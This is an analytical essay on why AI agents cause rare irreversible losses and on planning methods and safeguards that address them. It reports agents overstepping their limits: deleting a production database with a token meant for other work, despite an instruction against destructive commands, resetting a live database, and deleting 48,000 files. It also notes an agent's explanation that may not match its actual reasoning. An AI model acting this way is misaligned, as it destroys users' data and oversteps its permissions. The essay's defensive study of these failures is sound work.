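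Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also restore a permission it has already used. Suppose an employee gets a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, the employee restores the agent to the moment when it received the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts at this succeeded when the simulated server checked only that the approval was genuine. When the server kept a list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt.

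Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. For example, users reported that CrewAI sent emails again, that retries in n8n charged customers repeatedly, and that LangGraph ran tools a second time when it resumed. None of the frameworks guaranteed that each tool call would take effect exactly once. Most of the evidence consists of users' bug reports, some of which concern duplicated calls unrelated to checkpoints. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) later measured systematically how five frameworks behave when they resume. It describes the *ACRFence* evidence as a proof of concept and a survey of reported issues.

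Engineers who build distributed systems have long known this as the output commit problem. A program that returns to an earlier state can't take back messages it has already sent, so it should send a message only when it no longer needs to go back. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists several newer systems that save more than the agent's memory, including AgentRewind, which saves the agent's environment along with its context. Restoring the environment can bring back files on the agent's own machine, but it can't bring back money already sent to someone else's account.

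*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for returning a situation exactly to its earlier state. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A deleted message fails the last condition if anyone has already read it.

Their experiments also show that undoing an action can cause damage. When another person changed a file after the agent's edit, restoring the agent's saved copy erased that person's work. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created made the database look as it did before but destroyed a row that someone had since added. An agent that resets everything before each new attempt can therefore cause a loss even if the attempts are harmless.

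### What an error message changes

FF-Replan always replans with the same model, but a language-model agent can use an error message to revise its understanding of the situation. If the error shows that the agent lacks permission, it can stop repeating the call. If a payment times out, the agent can check the account before trying again. These responses address two of the dangers above: failures with a lasting cause and duplicated effects.

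An error can also prompt an agent to do something more dangerous than retry. FF-Replan chooses from a fixed list of actions, but a coding agent can write new commands and use whatever access it finds. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, gives an example from Prisma, whose software manages the structure of databases. When a database got into a state that older versions couldn't handle, they suggested a command that wipes the whole database. This is a reasonable way to start afresh on a developer's test copy, but people followed the suggestion on databases they needed, and later their agents did too. An agent that ignored the message and repeated its original command would probably just have failed again.

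*Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, a user's post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, reports that the agent repeated a deletion because it supposed that a build folder "may not have been fully cleared". The new commands deleted folders and everything in them, and wiped the user's files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent, while trying to undo an error, mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

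The retry formula assumes q stays the same, so it understates the risk for an agent that turns to more drastic commands. Suppose each attempt succeeds half the time, and the risk of irreversible harm rises from 0.1% on the first attempt to 1% on the second and 10% on the third. The total risk is about 3%. The agent makes a third attempt in only a quarter of tasks, but that attempt accounts for 80% of the risk. If the agent had instead repeated its original command up to three times, the risk would have been less than 0.2%.

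### The PocketOS database

Several data losses reported in 2026 followed a failed step, though none of the accounts describes an agent repeating one command until it did harm. On 24 April, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that its login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored in the same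 volume.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the database, according to Abdelwahab in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that this happened two days after the loss. So neither the agent nor PocketOS could undo the deletion, but Railway could. The recovery came too late to prevent disruption for the rental businesses, which had customers arriving to collect cars on Saturday morning.

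When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If so, it misjudged the current state, specifically what the volume contained. But a language model can explain its action afterward in a way that is plausible and doesn't match what led to it. The agent also quoted an instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, so it might have recognized the danger and gone ahead anyway.

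The command did what its documentation said, so chance played no visible part. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum about a loss on 13 April, an employee quotes the documentation's warning that the command permanently deletes the volume and its data. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, the customer explains that they deleted the wrong one of two volumes while trying to fix a failed deployment. Neither post mentions an AI agent, so people may well make the same mistake under similar conditions.

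The PocketOS agent sent the delete command once, so repetition didn't cause the loss. But the mismatch in its login details prompted it to look for another way forward, and it chose one far more dangerous than trying the login again.

### A live database in place of a test one

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* records another loss on 28 July. A developer had given Claude Opus 5, working in Claude Code, direct access to the live database of a personal web project and let it repair the database's structure on its own. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), an article based on the developer's Reddit post, reports that the agent then ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a disposable "shadow" database, which Prisma empties and rebuilds during the comparison, and the agent gave it the address of the live database.

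Prisma reset all 22 tables. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because Prisma rebuilt the database from outdated files that didn't include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

If the agent didn't know that Prisma empties the shadow database, it never considered the outcome that occurred. It could easily have missed this, since the command's name, "migrate diff", suggests a harmless comparison. If it did know, it must have mistaken the live database for a disposable one, and so been wrong about the current state. Antipov prefers the second explanation, but the agent would have entered the same command in both cases. In neither case did the agent dismiss a known risk as unlikely, and the account doesn't mention any earlier attempt with the same command.

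The agent's reaction was better than its plan. A few minutes later, when there was little left to protect, it wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and then told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Abdelwahab writes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse, but this agent stopped.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) is the fullest account and follows the developer's analysis. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. An existing script couldn't update the copy in place, so the agent wrote a new script that would delete the old copy first.

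The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders but point to other places on the disk. The new script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. Its log listed 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old copy. The script also damaged the project's local version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable.

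The agent evidently meant to delete files but expected to lose only copies. It may not have known that the folder contained junctions, or that its script would follow them; the accounts don't show which. The result was again certain, since the script would have deleted the same files every time it ran on that folder.

A failed step had a clearer role here than in July. Rerunning the old script would probably have failed again and left the live files alone. Instead, the agent chose a new method whose effects it hadn't tested.

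Replanning after every action also gave little protection, because the script combined tens of thousands of deletions into one action. An agent that deleted one folder and then checked the live project might have noticed the damage early. This agent didn't tell the developer that it had broken something until the script had finished.

### The television series that no agent deleted

The October case appears not to have involved an AI agent. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) relays a report from the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*. The newspaper's unnamed sources claimed that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, due to premiere on 22 November. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) already described the claim as disputed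 on 14 October.

Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found that a person had deleted the series by mistake, with no AI involved. Both Priestley and Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, report that a backup had also failed. A named programme director's account, backed by an investigation, is better evidence than the anonymous claim, so the case is not evidence of how agents plan.

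The case illustrates the difference between an irreversible loss and a dead end. The finished edit was gone, but the raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the series again. They could no longer meet the November date, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027.

### What these incidents cannot show

In all three cases that involved an agent, the command would have done the same damage on every run, unlike the database change that destroys data once in a hundred attempts. Even a planner that considered only the most likely outcome would have avoided these losses if it had understood the command and known what it would delete. The cases are therefore better evidence that the agent's model is wrong than that its planner ignores unlikely results.

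That pattern may partly reflect which losses people recognize as an agent's fault. If an agent deletes the wrong volume, its command is in the log. But if a server crash during a normally safe change destroys a database, the owner may blame the server and never ask why the agent skipped the backup. So such cases might seldom appear in the news even if agents often ignored rare risks.

The incidents also don't show how often agents destroy data, because none of the accounts gives the number of similar tasks that agents completed safely. Three losses could mean a rate of one in a thousand or one in a hundred million, depending on the total number of tasks. The number of losses is uncertain too. Spectacular cases attract attention, but a company may keep a loss private, and some owners may not have noticed theirs yet.

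Counting news reports doesn't solve this. The AI Incident Database lists three reports of the July loss, but they appear to go back to the same Reddit post. One dates the loss to early August, although Antipov wrote about it on 30 July. For the September loss, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer's post has since disappeared from Reddit. Antipov adds that nobody has independently confirmed the number of lost files.

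A useful estimate would need a complete record of agents' work, including the tasks where nothing went wrong. Even then, a company would need about 30,000 independent tasks without a loss to be 95% confident that fewer than one task in 10,000 ends in one. To find out whether agents are more likely than people to lose data, it would also need the rate at which people lose data when they do the same work with the same access.

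## Which methods from probabilistic planning carry over

Most remedies from probabilistic planning require a list of each action's possible outcomes, the probability of each, or a simulator that produces them at the right rate. An agent that plans with a learned model or a language model can rarely supply these for a loss that happens once in a hundred runs, and nobody knows how often agents destroy data. Judging whether someone could undo an action takes less information, and several research groups have built safeguards for language-model agents that check this. However, these safeguards mostly check the action's intended result, so they can still miss a rare accident.

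### Turning probabilities into costs

FF-Replan needs only a small change to take account of probabilities. Jiménez, Coles and Smith, in *Planning in probabilistic domains using a deterministic numeric planner*, split each action into one action per outcome, as all-outcomes determinization does, and give each a cost of −ln p, where p is the outcome's probability. Along a plan, these costs add up to

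−ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln pₙ = −ln(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)

so the cheapest plan is the one most likely to run exactly as written. In blocks world, where picking up a block works three times in four, a successful pick-up costs −ln 0.75, or about 0.29.

The tests covered six kinds of problem from the 2006 competition. In four of them, a planner that minimized these costs solved more problems than one that ignored them and stopped at the first plan it found. In tyre world, neither version did consistently better. In an air-travel domain, the cost-minimizing version solved fewer problems because planning took too long. Some of the gains may come from searching longer, since the comparison version didn't try to improve its first plan at all.

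The method measures the chance that every action has its intended outcome, which can differ greatly from the chance of eventually succeeding. If boarding a plane works one time in 20 and a failed attempt changes nothing, the method gives boarding a cost of −ln 0.05, or about 3. An action that succeeds 90% of the time and kills the agent otherwise gets a cost of about 0.1. The planner would choose the deadly action, although repeated attempts to board would always succeed eventually.

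The method also doesn't favor making a backup. Changing the database goes to plan 99% of the time whether or not a copy exists, so the plans with and without a backup get the same penalty, −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. The copy helps only when something goes wrong, and the method evaluates only the sequence in which nothing does. The method worked for the climber on the roof because calling for help avoids the dangerous climb altogether.

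Keyder and Geffner (2008), in *The HMDP Planner for Planning with Probabilities*, use c/p, an action's cost divided by its probability of success, as the expected cost of retrying until it succeeds. This is exact when failures change nothing. But the five-minute database change then takes an estimated 5/0.99 minutes, so a 1% risk of losing everything adds about three seconds. They acknowledge that splitting actions by outcome "ignores the undesired effects of actions", so their planner estimates danger separately. It groups similar states to make a smaller problem, keeps the probabilities, and solves that problem. It then chooses actions by danger first and distance to the goal second.

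Both methods need the outcomes and their probabilities in advance. Jiménez and colleagues call this a very restrictive assumption that most realistic problems don't satisfy. A learned model with a separate code for each chance event, such as Stochastic MuZero, can supply the outcomes and probabilities if its training data contain enough losses. A language model can list outcomes when prompted, but the models tested in GlobeBench seldom predicted side effects. The probabilities a language model gives also may not match real frequencies.

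### Simulating the rest of the task

Policy rollout needs a simulator. Yoon and colleagues describe a version that tries each available action in simulation, uses FF-Replan to choose every later action, and stops at the goal or a time limit. It repeats this several times and averages the lengths of the resulting plans. This technique improved on plain FF-Replan in the easier exploding-blocks problems of 2006.

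Rollout can show that a backup is worthwhile even though FF-Replan would never make one. If the simulated agent copies the database before making the change and then loses the data, FF-Replan replans and restores the copy, but if the agent makes the change first, there is no copy to restore. A run that fails this way must be counted as taking at least the full time limit, or the average would leave out the data loss. With a 1% risk, the backup has the better average only if a failed run is counted as more than about 1,005 minutes.

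However, rollout looks only one decision ahead. Suppose the disk is too full for a backup, so the agent must free space first. When rollout simulates freeing space, FF-Replan chooses the remaining steps and makes the change without a backup. Freeing space then looks like wasted time, so the agent skips it and never reaches the point where it could consider a backup.

Yoon and colleagues also discuss hindsight optimization, in which the planner draws random numbers to fix the result of each future action in advance, finds the best plan for that future, and notes the plan's first action. After many repetitions, it takes the action it noted most often. They expected this to work better than FF-Replan where chance matters. For a rare loss, though, this vote has the same defect as RAP's. In 99 futures out of 100 the database change will work, so the best plan skips the backup, and skipping it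 wins the vote. Averaging each first action's score over all the futures would take the rare loss into account.

*Planning with MDPs* explains that most planners need to list every possible result of an action, while UCT, a sampling method, needs only a simulator that can draw samples of those results. A simulator is easier to supply than a full list, since many learned models can generate samples and a language model can describe a possible future in words, as in WebDreamer. But the samples contain a loss only as often as the model predicts one. An agent could instead rehearse on a copy of the real database, which needs no model and also serves as a backup.

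### Giving dead ends a value

When an agent may never reach the goal, it can maximize the probability of reaching it instead of minimizing the expected cost. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Revisiting Goal Probability Analysis in Probabilistic Planning*, give goals a value of 1 and states with no way forward a value of 0. For every other state,

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s′|s,a) · V(s′)

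If the goal is to change the database without losing data, changing it directly has a value of 0.99 and backing it up first has a value of 1, so the agent backs it up first.

This objective gives no weight to time, so an agent would accept a week's delay to remove a risk of one in a million. Steinmetz and colleagues also consider a less extreme version, in which the planner only has to determine whether some policy reaches the goal with at least a chosen probability θ. Their search keeps upper and lower bounds on the best achievable probability and stops when the lower bound reaches θ or the upper bound falls below it. A user who demanded 99.5% would rule out the direct change and accept the backup. In another version, the agent must reach the goal within a fixed budget, which could represent a deadline.

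Determinization, which lets the agent choose the outcome of every action, is useful for finding dead ends. If the agent can't reach the goal even then, the state must be a dead end. Steinmetz and colleagues use fast estimates of this kind to discard such states. On 1,089 test problems, dead-end detection raised the share of problems solved by 12%. Stopping early raised it by 8% for a θ of 0.2 and by 7% for a θ of 0.9.

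A threshold for each task can allow many losses in total. An agent that just meets a 99.9% success threshold on each of 1,000 independent tasks has a 63% chance of failing at least once.

Another approach gives failure a finite penalty D:

V(s) = min( D, min over a of { C(s,a) + Σ T(s′|s,a) · V(s′) } )

Goals have a value of 0, and dead ends have a value of D. The agent can give up in any state by accepting a penalty of D, so no state has a value above D. If losing the data is a dead end, D replaces the rebuilding time L, and the agent makes the backup if D exceeds 1,000 minutes.

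The formula assigns the same penalty, D, to giving up and to causing a disaster. Suppose D is 2,000 minutes and the only remaining way to make the change has a 90% chance of destroying the data. The expected total for trying it is 5 + 0.9 · 2,000 = 1,805 minutes, which is less than the 2,000 for giving up, so the agent tries it. The formula doesn't account for the fact that giving up would have left the data intact.

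Objectives based only on the goal also miss irreversible harm that leaves the goal within reach. The automatic cleaner in the laptop example deletes the holiday photos in 4% of runs, and the owner can still file the tax return. Such harm needs its own cost. If h(s,s′) is the value of whatever is permanently lost between one state and the next, the expected cost of an action becomes

C(s,a) + Σ T(s′|s,a) · { h(s,s′) + V(s′) }

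The cleaner saves 19 minutes, so if the photos were worth more than 475 minutes to the owner, they alone would justify deleting files by hand. An agent that gives up before the change now incurs D but not h, which removes the reason to gamble.

These objectives are among the easier remedies to transfer because they change how an agent scores results, not how it predicts them. A learned value function can estimate the chance of success if it is trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. A language-model agent that scores imagined futures needs a wider scale. On WebDreamer's scale, where a completed task scores 1 and an agent on track scores 0.5, losing the database would have to score below −49 before a 1% risk justified a backup. Someone still has to decide how to score each possible loss, and the planner has to predict that the loss could happen.

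### Why more samples are a weak remedy

Drawing more futures seems like a simple way to notice it. If an event has probability p, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| True risk | Missed by 20 samples | Missed by 100 samples | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | Under 0.01% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |
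| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 29,956 |

The number of samples grows roughly as 3/p. A language-model agent that compared five actions by sampling 299 futures for each would need 1,495 predictions for one decision, even if it looked only one step ahead.

The samples also have to come from an accurate model. If the real risk is 1% but the model generates losses 0.1% of the time, a set of 299 samples will contain no losses 74% of the time. If the model never generates a loss, no number of samples is enough. With language models, repeated answers to one prompt can also all omit the same outcome.

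It takes much less work to name the dangerous result once and give it its own branch and weight, as a chance node does. The agent could identify the worst plausible result, estimate its probability and multiply by the harm. The probability estimate can be rough, since anything above about 0.14% justifies the backup in the database example. But the agent must first recognize that the data might be lost.

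The methods differ in what they ask of an agent:

| Method | What it needs | Learned model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs based on probability | Every outcome and its probability | Only if it represents outcomes separately | Can list some outcomes; probabilities uncertain |
| Policy rollout | A simulator with realistic rates | Yes, if it has learned the losses | Yes, in words, but with many calls |
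| Highest chance of success | Outcomes and probabilities, or success rates from experience | A value function can estimate it | Can give a rough judgment |
| Penalties for failure and harm | The above, plus a value for each loss | Through the reward | Through instructions or the scoring scale |

### Postponing destructive clicks

Agents can also classify actions by type instead of estimating probabilities. Dihan and colleagues built their web agent, WebOperator, around the difference between safe actions, which affect only what the browser shows, and destructive ones, which make lasting changes. Before each action, the agent uses simple rules to guess which kind it is. It treats links as safe, and buttons and the Enter key as potentially destructive, except for buttons with labels such as "back" or "search".

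After a click, WebOperator checks the traffic between the browser and the website. It treats the action as safe if the requests only fetch data, and as destructive if any of them submit, change or delete data. After a destructive action, it rules out returning to earlier pages and restarts its search from the current one.

WebOperator generally tries safe actions first. When its queue is full, it keeps only the most promising destructive action. To return to an earlier page, it repeats the necessary steps in a second browser tab, compares each page with a saved copy, and abandons the attempt if they don't match.

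With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the 812 WebArena tasks, compared with 19.2% for Koh and colleagues' tree search using the same model. A breakdown on 155 tasks shows where the improvement came from. An agent that proposed several actions but didn't search completed 54.8%, and adding plain tree search lowered this to 51.6%. Adding special handling of destructive actions and a faster way of going back didn't change the result. A new rule for choosing actions, which postpones destructive ones among other things, raised it to 58.7%. The second browser tab raised it to 60.0%, a gain of only two tasks.

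These results measure completed tasks, not damage avoided. Only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance turned out to be destructive, but missed destructive actions matter more for safety than false alarms. A link that deletes something would pass the first check, and the traffic check would catch it only after the deletion. The second tab, which Dihan and colleagues describe as a backup for such errors, normally shares an account and a server with the first, so an order placed in either tab is real.

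WebOperator's approach has a clear advantage for the database change because it treats any request that alters the database as destructive, however rarely the request goes wrong. But postponing the change doesn't protect the data. If the task requires the change, the agent will eventually make it, and the method doesn't prompt the agent to copy the data first.

### Looking for a way back before acting

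Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that checks each tool call before the agent makes it. If the call would change something, POLAR looks for a sequence of other calls that would reverse it. It relies on rules written by a person, which put the effects of each tool into five groups:

| Effect of the call | Score for that step |
|---|---|
| Another call reverses it exactly | w |
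| Another call reverses it if a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another call compensates for it, with some loss | w · (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up permanently | 0 |
| It affects something outside the system | 0 |

Here w is the rule writer's confidence in the rule, between 0 and 1, and the loss is a number the writer assigns to things such as cancellation fees. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, if the loss from cancelling a booking is 0.25, the booking scores at most 0.75 and POLAR blocks it.

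The group with a condition fits the database example well. A rule could classify the change as reversible if a recent copy exists. POLAR would then block the change until the agent had made a copy, without anyone estimating the risk.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Six models each attempted 50 tasks three times in each setting. The table gives each model's average reward, first without POLAR and then with it:

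| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

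POLAR raised the reward in eight of the 18 combinations. It helped the weaker models with airline tasks and did the most harm to the two strongest models in retail, where both lost more than half their reward. A likely reason is that a strong agent makes fewer mistakes for POLAR to catch, while POLAR still blocks irreversible actions that the customer wants, though Kang and colleagues offer this only as a possible interpretation. They add that reward doesn't measure prevented harm, and that some of the gain may come from blocking more calls in general.

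POLAR's protection depends on which effects the rule writer considered, because it checks a call's intended effect and doesn't simulate the complete result. If the writer considers only the column that the database change adds, the natural reverse is to remove that column. POLAR would find this reverse and approve the call, but removing the column doesn't bring back lost rows. POLAR would then make the same omission as FF-Replan, even though it never plans on a most likely outcome.

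### Labelling tools by reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose a common set of labels for agents' tools, called Reversibility Classes. R0 covers calls that only read, and R1 covers changes that the agent can reverse exactly. R2 allows a small remaining difference that the user accepts. R3 and R4 cover more serious effects, and R4 includes sending information to outsiders and any call that the system doesn't recognize. The standard version requires a person's approval before any call labelled R2 or higher. A tool's label can depend on its inputs.

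They drafted labels for 536 tools with help from an AI system, and their checks show how uncertain such labels are. For 481 of the tools, they could compare their labels with hints from the tools' makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive", and they found disagreements on 118. For 20 tools, following the makers' hints would have let a call through without the approval that the draft labels required.

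In another check, Sufi approved ratings for 148 tools, most of them proposed by an AI system. Only 75 matched the draft, and 67 were more cautious. The disagreements often came from different assumptions about matters such as whether an outsider might have seen a change. Neither set is a reliable standard for judging the other.

They also applied the labels to 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which included attempts to hijack the agent through planted text. In 29 successful attacks, they could link the harm to a particular action. The system would have asked for approval before that action in all 29, while a simpler rule based on reading and writing would have done so in 18. The system would have asked in the other 11 only because it treats visiting a web page as a possible leak.

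In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, for about 22% of calls. No agent or user took part in this replay, so it can't show whether people would have approved the right actions. Someone who has to answer so many requests may start approving them without reading them.

The labels also leave out rare accidents, because each class describes a call that succeeds as requested. Waghmare and Sufi place tool malfunctions outside their system. A database change that normally works could therefore get a low label despite a 1% risk of destroying everything. To cover that risk, someone would have to label the change by its worst plausible result.

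### Making actions reversible

A program can lower an action's class by first saving the earlier state. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, it must confirm the copy before making the call, and if the copy fails, the action keeps its original class. In the recorded runs, 15 of 59 additions to files met the conditions for lowering the class, and all 15 simulated restorations worked. However, 14 of the 15 were in runs that contained an attack, so copying removed only one approval request from the ordinary runs.

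Restoring a copy can erase other people's later work, so Waghmare and Sufi also tested restoring a file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, and merging the versions. Merging kept a colleague's work when it was in a separate paragraph and postponed the decision when the edits overlapped. One reversal they had expected to be exact, undoing a commit in the version-control program Git, did not restore the record of an unfinished merge.

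*Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a stack of goals, so that when a step fails it can add a missing preparation or return to an earlier goal. This raised success on one benchmark by up to 22 percentage points over ReAct. But the method changes only the agent's plan and does not undo actions the agent has already taken.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study agents whose users change their minds during a task. They divide actions into those that change nothing, those that can be undone exactly, those that can only be compensated for, and those that are irreversible. They conclude that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility", because no planner can take back a payment that has settled. Better planning can reduce wasted work, but only different tools can reduce the remaining losses, such as tools with a cancel function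 or procedures that leave irreversible steps until last.

When a user changes a request, one program finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and has no exact reverse. It undoes or compensates for everything from that action onwards and keeps the earlier work. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, this produced results about as good as starting again and wasted about a fifteenth as many steps.

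The test used simulated tools with correct labels supplied in advance. On real systems, a wrong label could make the program keep something harmful or try a reversal that doesn't work. The conflicts also came from users changing what they wanted rather than from accidents, so the program had exact information about what each action had done. After an accident, an agent that doesn't detect the damage, such as an emptied database, would not start undoing it.

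There is still little research on recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. It finds more work on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from errors, and calls rollback "the rarest capability".

### Predicting, avoiding or undoing

An agent can therefore deal with a rare loss by predicting it, by avoiding actions that nobody can reverse, or by arranging a way to reverse them. Suppose that restoring the database from a backup takes an hour. The expected times for the change are then:

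| Strategy | True risk 1% | True risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rare loss | 77 minutes | 5.7 minutes |
| Predict the risk correctly and choose accordingly | 15.6 minutes | 5.7 minutes |
| Always make a backup | 15.6 minutes | 15.0 minutes |
| Refuse unless a person approves | Waiting time, then as above | Waiting time, then as above |

Correct prediction gives the best result in both columns, but it requires knowing whether the risk is nearer 1% or 0.01%. An agent would need tens of thousands of recorded changes to learn the lower figure from experience. An agent that always makes a backup only needs to know that the data could be lost and that a copy would restore it. If the backup works, this policy loses at most about ten minutes compared with the best choice, whatever the risk.

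Those minutes add up when the risk is small. Over 1,000 changes, each with a 0.01% risk, the agent would spend about 155 hours more than necessary. Other ways of making an action reversible also cause delay. A mail program can hold each message for ten minutes so the agent can withdraw it, but every message then arrives ten minutes late.

An agent can also avoid irreversible actions without estimating probabilities, but it then leaves some tasks unfinished, as POLAR's retail results show. If the agent asks for approval, some actions are delayed rather than refused. This helps only if the approver knows more about the danger than the agent does. Someone who sees a routine request to change a database may also overlook the 1% risk.

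If a change has a 1% chance of causing permanent loss, a backup that fails independently in 2% of cases reduces that risk to 0.02%. But the failures may not be independent, as when one command deleted both PocketOS's database and its backups. A backup gives much better protection if the agent has no permission to delete it.

It also helps if the tool automatically copies a database before emptying it, because this protects the data even when the agent is wrong about what it is deleting. The agent that reset a live database in July may have believed that the database was disposable, in which case it would have seen no need for a backup.

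None of this can take back information that an outsider has already read, and a settled payment may be just as final. Before sharing information or making a payment, the agent can still wait, ask someone or estimate the risk. A short delay helps only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends.
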